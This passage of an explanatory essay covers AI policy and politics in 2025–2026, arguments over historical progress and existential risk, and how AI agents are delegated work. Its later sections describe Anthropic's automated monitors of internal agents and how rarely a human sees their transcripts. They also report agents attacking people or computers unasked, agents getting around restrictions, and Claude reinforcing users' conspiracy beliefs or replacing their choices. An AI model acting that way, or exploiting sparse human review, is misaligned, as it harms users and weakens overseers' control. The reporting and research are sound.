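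Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he comes closer to the optimists. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die of something without it. He considers only people who already exist, and he counts years of life, not deaths. Suppose they have about 40 years left on average, but would live for about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying as low as a healthy young adult's. If they had to choose between superintelligence now and never, and it would kill them with probability p, they would gain years on average as long as

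(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%.

This figure assumes that the choice is now or never. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, he finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly until AI is very capable, then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A late pause makes sense if researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now. He thinks current models offer a great deal of insight into how to build AI well.

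### From SB 1047 to a campaign fund

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He may mean only that people of any party can want growth. But anyone who thinks, as he does, that regulation threatens growth has a good reason to go into politics.

His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned in 2024 against SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Developers of these models would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if it helped cause a disaster. Opponents said this would drive away start-ups and people who release models openly, who can't control what others do with them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large, costly models regardless of how people used them. Andreessen's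 story about bootleggers fits this episode poorly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic, after getting some changes, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Wiener succeeded in 2025 with a narrower law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores was promoting the RAISE Act, which Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes as a transparency bill that the technology industry fiercely opposed. Both men announced runs for Congress that October.

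By then, Andreessen's firm had launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors included Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supported candidates from both parties who preferred a national framework for AI to differing state laws. Supporters of stricter rules had their own fund, Public First, whose backers included Anthropic and Amodei.

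The two funds fought hardest over Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. It is hard to say whether Leading the Future's money decided the race, since Public First spent nearly twice as much. By targeting Bores, Leading the Future opposed much more than the licences and surveillance that Toner criticizes, since she thinks dynamists should welcome transparency. The win led OpenAI's employees to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million.

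### One national rule or fifty

Like Leading the Future, the Trump administration disliked state AI laws, but it couldn't get Congress to preempt (override) them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

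The industry's best argument is about cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, so a company that sells in every state has reason to want a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade association's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the association itself chose the assumptions about adoption.

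Followers of Hayek should find federal preemption of state AI laws awkward, because if nobody knows in advance which rules will work, it seems wise to let fifty states try different ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, makes this argument in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), calling the states "laboratories of democracy". An optimist can answer that a company selling the same model everywhere has to obey every state at once, so the strictest state in effect decides for the others. That is a good reason to have one national rule about how companies build their models, but a much weaker reason to have no rule until Congress agrees on one.

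Some of the pressure on states worked without a new federal law. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before a court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new version relies on notices, and EPIC thinks it drops many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also denies that the Federal Trade Commission can override state laws, as the commission proposed to do in July.

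The administration also restricted AI companies at times. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls. The government withdrew them at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A published rule would have left officials less discretion to decide case by case which models a company may offer and to whom, which is the kind of power that optimists fear from licensing.

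In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan looked for a compromise. Their first draft, in June, would have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI". In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of Aguirre's cap. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on those developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

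### Whether companies could slow down together

Most of this was about who should make the rules, not how fast AI should advance. The question of speed became prominent in the second half of 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei's essay followed in September. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

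Competing AI companies could each sincerely want a slower race and still be unwilling to slow down alone. A company that spends an extra six months testing its next model may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if all of them spend the six months, nobody falls behind. Each company therefore needs to know that the others are keeping their promises, which is why Amodei thinks permanent evaluators inside the companies would make voluntary agreements work better.

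Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI. The newspaper's reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei did want to deny China advanced chips. It shows why his third step would be difficult: the measures that make Americans feel safe enough to slow down also give China a reason to refuse.

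On 29 September, Trump and six companies settled for a milder measure, a voluntary White House accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The groups it is supposed to consult include consumers and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

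### The November elections

AI had become unpopular by the congressional elections of November 2026. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI funds changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future and Public First both stayed out of most general-election races, after doing much of their campaigning in the primaries.

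Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had a much higher success rate, but a fund can achieve one by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the writer Molly White (2026) describes this pattern in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main fund, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

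Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races also lost, including Republicans in North Carolina and Montana, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) covers the fund's most surprising defeat, that of the Republican senator Darline Graham in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit reports that the fund spent more than $4.1 million on her, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) gives $4.8 million and attributes it to a new, closely linked fund.

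Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but they are weaker evidence than he suggested. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and a Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, thought that voters cared most about the war with Iran and its effects at home. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Because the question combined the two, that figure may include people who voted against data centres because of their electricity bills and have never thought about losing control of AI.

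Some winners did care specifically about AI safety. Wiener will enter the House, as will Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology tycoons of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. Even some of Leading the Future's candidates wanted regulation. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

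Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, so their philosophy has become political in practice. Many people seem to want more regulation, which is a difficulty for anyone who trusts free people to decide for themselves. An optimist can reply that people choose more carefully as customers than as voters, because customers bear the consequences of their own mistakes, while a single vote hardly ever changes anything. This argument is respectable in economics, but it means that the optimist trusts people's judgement less when they vote.

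### The position in December 2026

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The bill would now let stricter state laws stand, and would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Amodei also opposes broad preemption, and he offers five principles in his second essay as a minimum for legislation.

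More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees some support in both parties for mandatory kill switches and even a ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence, an incoming Democrat from Michigan, has called for a pause in AI development.

None of this will easily become law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. A fund that loses most of the close elections it enters may still have enough allies in Congress to block a bill. Limits on selling chips to China, which would slow Chinese AI companies rather than American ones, have better prospects because the House leaders of both parties want to add some to the annual defence bill.

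The accord is moving faster than legislation. Officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed that by 31 December each company would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and that by 31 January it would have minimum standards for internal controls. Auditors could catch some dangerous behaviour early, but the companies will choose and pay them, and none of these deadlines limits how fast anyone improves a model.

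States may well regulate AI before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and members of both parties are interested in regulating AI. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in the year. It would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems.

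## Whether past progress is a guide to AI

Many opponents of AI regulation think history supports their position. People have feared many inventions, from railways to test-tube babies, and nearly all of these turned out to be worth having. Whether that should reassure anyone about AI depends on what produced the progress and on whether AI is similar enough to those earlier inventions.

### The record since 1800

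In 1800, around 43% of newborns died before their fifth birthday. By 2021 only 4% did, according to the updated version of Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016). Child mortality fell in poor countries too. Africa's average rate in 2018 was lower than Europe's in 1950, as Our World in Data notes elsewhere.

Life expectancy has doubled in every region. During the Industrial Revolution the European average never exceeded about 35 years, according to The Week's *Seven charts that show the world is becoming a better place*, and the United Nations now puts the world average at about 73. The earlier average was low partly because many children died. If a third of children died at an average age of one, the others must have lived to about 52 on average to produce a figure of 35. Much of the gain therefore comes from fewer children dying.

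The Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical incomes, estimates that inflation-adjusted output per person rose about fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018. Nearly 80% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and fewer than 10% did in 2019. Roughly 800 million people are still extremely poor, about as many as in 1820, but the number who are better off has grown from a couple of hundred million to more than 7 billion.

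The early figures are rough and definitions change, but neither problem comes close to reversing the trend. For years before 1932, Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* (2026) relies on estimates by Gapminder, a foundation that compiles historical statistics. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* extrapolates a poverty rate of around 60% for 1950, while the historical series behind the 80% figure gives about half. Sherwood News reports that the poverty line rose from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the count.

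The recent slowdown is more troubling. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. The death rate fell by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since then. At the earlier pace it would halve in about 18 years, and at the present pace in about 46. The extreme poverty rate is about 10% in 2026, only three percentage points lower than in 2015, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) points out that proven, low-cost measures could save most of the children who still die, so they mostly don't need new inventions.

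### What produced the progress

According to Our World in Data's history, prosperity, housing and sanitation at first did more for health than medicine did. Optimists can fairly credit much of that prosperity to people who were free to invent and trade. One of their best cases is China, where extreme poverty fell enormously after the government let farmers sell more of their own crops and allowed people to start businesses. But public authorities had to organize much of what made cities healthy, because a family can't buy a sewer system for itself and is better protected by a vaccine if its neighbours are vaccinated too.

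The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson question whether new technology automatically benefits ordinary people. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they describe how medieval lords and monasteries kept most of the gains from better mills, and how the cotton gin made slavery in the American South more profitable. In Britain's early factories, people worked longer hours for decades while their real wages hardly rose. Acemoglu and Johnson think the gains spread later because new industries such as the railways needed more workers, and because those workers won unions, votes and factory laws.

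An optimist has good replies to some of this. Medieval lords often forbade rival mills, and slavery is the opposite of letting people decide for themselves, so neither case shows what free markets do. British wages also began to rise clearly around the middle of the nineteenth century, when most workers had neither a vote nor a union. Employers presumably paid more because they were competing for labour. But this last reply only works if technology makes employers want more workers, and AI might make them want fewer.

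### Smog, acid rain and the ozone layer

Buterin's examples of progress through deliberate effort include smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, and the three cases support him to different degrees.

London's smog of 1952 killed an estimated 12,000 people in a fortnight and led Parliament to pass the Clean Air Act of 1956. That account comes from the free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Ten reasons to be cheerful, part 10*, which has no obvious motive to flatter regulators. Still, the law doesn't deserve all the credit, because London's air had been even dirtier in the late nineteenth century and was already improving. The same streets were once awash with horse manure, and motor vehicles solved that problem without anyone banning horses. (They then filled the air with exhaust fumes.)

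Acid rain came largely from sulphur dioxide, which power stations release when they burn coal. In 1990 the United States limited power stations' total emissions and let companies trade permits within that limit. Those emissions have since fallen by more than 90%. The government decided how much pollution to allow, while each company used its knowledge of its own plants to decide whether to cut emissions or buy permits. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge helps explain why the cuts were cheap, but not where the limit came from.

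Saving the ozone layer took the most deliberate effort. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) attributes the treaty's success to binding deadlines, trade sanctions against countries that stayed out and, above all, a fund that helped poorer countries switch to alternatives. China and India had been sceptical because rich countries had done nearly all the damage.

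People who want a treaty on AI often cite this success, but it may have been unusually easy. In a discussion on Dlal's page at the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that only a few factories made CFCs and that substitutes were readily available. Another replies that a handful of laboratories, all in one country, build the leading AI models. But Chinese companies are close behind, and the reply doesn't address substitutes. A company that gives up a powerful AI agent may have nothing to replace it.

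Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that markets produce safety well on their own when customers can see the harm at once. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years because passengers don't want to fly with airlines whose planes crash. Markets do poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many of the dangers of superintelligent AI to be of these less visible kinds.

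If optimists count clean-air laws and treaties as achievements of free people, they can't use the same record as an argument against regulation. In all three cases, the damage also built up slowly enough for people to notice it, argue about it and do something, and this matters for the comparison with AI. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty.

### Three problems older than AI

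Ngo names three ways technology had made the world more dangerous before AI. One is that wars have become more destructive. Machine guns and rapid-firing artillery made the First World War a slaughter, the Second ended with whole cities burned or bombed with nuclear weapons, and the Cold War could have been far worse. Optimists reply that growing wealth has made wars much rarer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin adds that Germany was a much better place to live in 1955 than in 1930, despite everything in between.

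Rarer wars are not necessarily less dangerous, though. If wars became ten times rarer but a hundred times deadlier, the expected number of deaths would rise tenfold, even though the world would look more peaceful for a long time. Germany's recovery also depended on people and countries surviving to rebuild it.

Ngo's second problem is exploitation. Better ships and weapons helped make the Atlantic slave trade possible, and modern states killed civilians on an industrial scale. His present-day example is factory farming, which spread less than a century ago after advances in logistics and disease control. He estimates that it now kills about as many animals each year as the number of humans who have ever lived. Optimists expect tastier substitutes and cheap meat grown without animals to end factory farming. They may be right, but so far technology has made the problem larger. Factory farming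 is also a difficult case for anyone who judges progress by human choices, since the animals have no part in them.

The third problem is that a reckless or malicious person can do more damage than before. Ngo worries most about research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thinks such research probably caused the Covid pandemic, though this remains disputed. Optimists can point out that supply chains held up remarkably well during that pandemic and that scientists developed vaccines within a year. For engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons, Ngo suggests on the optimists' behalf that we might stumble through, as we have so far. This is the weakest of the three replies because it relies on past survival as evidence of safety.

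### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom uses the urn and its possible black ball to illustrate the claim that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present situation, in which governments cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible or get every country to cooperate, and a few people would want to cause a catastrophe.

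Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Cities might not have survived. Only the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium protects us, and that difficulty is a matter of luck. Nielsen writes that the weapons designer Ted Taylor said one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it, and that at least two people later came up with plausible designs.

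Scientists can also misjudge what they are about to release. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons, because a form of lithium that they thought would do nothing took part in the reaction. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. In 1946, physicists had calculated that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere and kill nearly everyone. Nielsen is glad that scientists were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

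He prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 much smaller groups could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction. This version is easier to discuss because it doesn't depend on a single fatal invention, and it allows for institutions making the world safer as well.

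A sceptic can fairly object that Bostrom's hypothesis is nearly impossible to test, because until somebody draws a black ball, the world looks the same whether or not the urn contains one. The same objection applies equally to anyone who cites the world's survival as proof that there are no black balls.

### How little 200 safe years can show

Suppose that technology had a constant chance p of destroying civilization each year. The probability of getting through 200 years would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. At p = 1.5% this is about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard of confidence, two centuries of survival rule out only yearly risks higher than about 1.5%. A risk of 1.5% may sound small, but over a century it adds up to

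1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The record is therefore compatible with any chance of ruin in the next hundred years from zero to 78%. The calculation sets only this upper limit and doesn't estimate the actual risk, which most people would put far lower.

Shorter records rule out even less. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years, which by the same reasoning rules out only yearly risks above about 3.6%. Our species has existed for roughly 200,000 years, which gives a much lower limit of about 0.0015% a year, but that limit applies to risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, not to things people have invented since. We have no such record for AI that is more capable than people.

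The reasoning also treats each year as equally risky. If the danger comes from discoveries, a year's risk depends on how many discoveries are made in it. Nielsen points out that humans, who work slowly, found all the threats we know about, and that superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. If each year's worth of discoveries carries a 1.5% risk and AI fitted ten years' worth into one, the risk for that year would be about 14%. AI would also speed up the discovery of defences, but putting them in place often depends on institutions, which may not move ten times faster.

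Survivors have a further reason to distrust their own record as evidence of safety. If you ask a room of skydivers whether their parachutes have ever failed completely, nearly all of them will say no, however dangerous the sport is, because most people whose parachutes failed completely are dead. In the same way, only people whose civilization has survived can look back over its history, so they will always find that it has never ended, however great the risks were.

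Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence. Imagine 1,000 planets with civilizations, half of them perfectly safe and half with a 1.5% risk of dying out each year. After 200 years, all 500 safe civilizations remain, but only about 24 of the others. If we could treat ourselves as a random choice among the survivors, we would probably be on a safe planet, and our survival would be evidence of safety after all. But we can observe only one planet, and we don't know the original mix of safe and risky ones. Philosophers dispute whether we may reason as if we had been drawn from such a group.

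Near misses are more useful, because people survive to study them. Nielsen counts at least two occasions on which one man stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange, naming Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. If each incident had a one in three chance of ending in war, which is only a guess, the chance that at least one would have was 56%. Yet a life-expectancy chart shows nothing unusual in either year. Optimists can take some comfort from smaller disasters, since the worst events of the past two centuries killed perhaps 3% of humanity, not 30%. This record is reasonable evidence about wars and natural epidemics, but weak evidence about kinds of disaster that haven't yet had a chance to happen.

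### Printing press or new species

The choice of comparison may matter more than any of these calculations. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin asked which group of past events AI belongs to. It could be another invention like the printing press, which angered many people and turned out to be obviously good. Or it could belong to a much rarer series in which a more capable species arrives and replaces a weaker one, often unkindly. In his essay, his examples of this rarer series are humans overtaking monkeys, the appearance of multicellular life, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook human muscle.

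If AI is like the printing press, we should expect disruption and some misuse, followed by large benefits as people adapt. Printers spread witch-hunting manuals as well as scientific works, but people decided what to print and what to believe. On this analogy, the worst harm would come from AI's users, and improvements should generally make AI easier to direct, as they have with most machines.

If AI is like a new species, our future will depend mainly on what AIs aim at and whether they need us. Controlling them will probably get harder as they improve. They could harm us without hating us, just as humans have wiped out many species merely because it was convenient.

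The comparison with a new species also has weaknesses. There are only a few cases, and the weaker species never designed the stronger one, tested it or decided which versions to keep. The outcomes were also mixed. Bacteria are still doing well billions of years after larger organisms appeared, and far more chickens are alive today than there would be without humans, although few people would want to live as those chickens do. History is therefore much better evidence that the weaker species will lose control than that it will die out.

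Someone who can't decide which comparison fits AI can give each some weight. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is like the printing press, with a 0.1% risk of ruin, and a 20% chance that it is like a new species, with a 30% risk. Her overall estimate of the risk is about 6%, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison she thinks less likely. The excellent record of ordinary inventions barely affects her estimate, because it can't show that AI is one of them.

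Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8% or 9% in 2024. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called a figure of around 10% almost as inconvenient as possible. Wiblin said he would favour going as fast as possible if the chance were one in a thousand, and that doing so would be crazy if it were one in two, but that it is unclear what to do in between.

The way AI systems fail could help people choose between the two comparisons, because a failing tool usually stops or does its job badly, while an agent with aims of its own may do something else very well. The printing press would look like the worse comparison if AI agents found ways around the restrictions people put on them, especially if more capable agents did so more often. It would look like the better one if each new generation needed less supervision and stayed within its limits even when breaking them would help it finish a task.

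Economic growth in the early years is compatible with either view. So are high scores on tests of ability, because AI could be very powerful and still be only a tool. In 2024 Buterin thought that AI had so far been only a tool but was moving towards something more.

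## What AI agents do with the decisions people hand them

How AI agents handle real work can help show whether AI is more like the printing press or a new species. By late 2026, one leading company had measured how much of its research it leaves to AI, and researchers had searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that users were giving up their own judgement. In several tests, agents had also attacked people or computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

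### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that measures the share of its research and development that its AI, Claude, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

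Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the models had rated too generously and mistaken one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4, that alone would have added about 7 percentage points. But generous ratings would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% unless they had also become much more generous since February.

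Leading a task is also different from choosing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates this with an employee's career. A new engineer fixes a button that someone else has reported broken, a more experienced one works out why a network is slow, and senior people decide what the team should build next. Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was far behind them at choosing goals. So Anthropic's staff have handed over many decisions about how to do things and far fewer about what to do. Decisions about how to do things can still take plenty of judgement, as they did for the agent that had to weigh an old man's safety against his independence.

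METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role. Even so, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and very roughly attributed 80% of the increase to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

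In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate could be consistent with their work overall going only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made tasks that had originally taken about 55% of the time 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The remaining 45%, whether spent waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run, would then limit the overall speed.

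Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

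### Who watches 30,000 agents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by supervising AI. Anthropic, where agents do a lot of the work, uses an automatic monitor to check their actions before they take them. By the company's figures, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

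A second system scans records of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. A person therefore sees roughly one transcript in every one or two million through this channel. The engineers who set the tasks also see some of the agents' work, but most of the systematic checking is already automatic, and people rely on software to select the cases they review.

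People outside Anthropic are also giving agents more autonomy. Claude Code is a tool that writes and runs computer programs on a user's behalf. In a study of about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic notes that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were only part of the cause and that people were also becoming more willing to let the agent keep working. Experienced users more often let it act without asking for approval.

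Programmers probably aren't typical users of AI agents, because they can test a program in seconds, while someone organizing an old man's care may wait months to find out whether the plan works. In an early 2026 survey of social scientists, 81% of respondents had tried chatbots, but only 20% used coding agents in their research. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, finds that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

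### Users who let Claude decide for them

Users lose little by handing an AI a programming task if the program works, but handing over a decision about whom to trust or what to say to a partner is more serious. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tried to find out how often people hand over such decisions. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to give up actions and decisions that depend on their own values.

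The researchers had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 so that nobody needed to read users' messages. On a four-level scale from none to severe, its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on such a short scale, because a rater who always confused mild cases with moderate ones would still meet it.

About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude agreed that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them. Severe potential to replace people's values or decisions was rarer still. The researchers also found evidence of actual harm to users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to their actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed case in which Claude had replaced someone's values.

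A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 in which someone acted against their own values. The true number may well be higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice seldom return to say so. In one recurring pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, then sent the messages almost unchanged. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

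The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which makes up about 40% of use. People therefore seem to be disempowered least in programming, even though they delegate most there. The researchers also distinguish losing a skill from losing control. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but she still chooses where to go.

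The researchers found that users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This is awkward for techno-optimists, who rely on customers to reject what fails, because these users seem to have liked the conversations, at least at the time. Developers often train models on such approval, so competition could make the problem worse. In the researchers' tests, even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

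Cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study's data don't show whether this reflects a change in who sends feedback. The study also doesn't measure gradual disempowerment, which concerns whole economies and states rather than individual conversations.

### Testing for consistent preferences

A person who defers to an AI is affected by whatever preferences it has. *Utility Engineering*, which found that more capable language models state more coherent preferences, needed some way to measure coherence. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on its approach, describes the method as a Thurstonian model, after a technique for ranking things from many pairwise choices. Each option gets an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for the language model answering differently on different occasions. The chance that it picks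 A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in value into a probability. For example, suppose A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, all with a spread of 1. The language model should pick A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. If it actually picked A over C only half the time, no single scale of value would fit its choices well. *Utility Engineering* also examines gambles. A model with a consistent scale should value an even chance of something worth 10 or nothing at about 5.

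The results of such tests can depend on how researchers word the choice. A model might prefer A to B 95% of the time with one wording and 35% with another. A formula may fit the 65% average well without describing the model's behaviour under either wording. The results could also depend on the order of the options or whether "neither" is an allowed answer.

Users want an agent to be somewhat sensitive to wording. If a daughter tells her father's care agent "keep Dad safe", it should act differently than if she writes "let Dad live his own life". It would be worrying if the agent chose differently because she had listed the same two options in a different order. An agent whose preferences shift like that is less likely to pursue a hidden goal for years, but nobody can rely on it, and the daughter can't predict from its answers to a questionnaire what it will do when her father wants to use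 the stairs.

### Agents that shop and bargain

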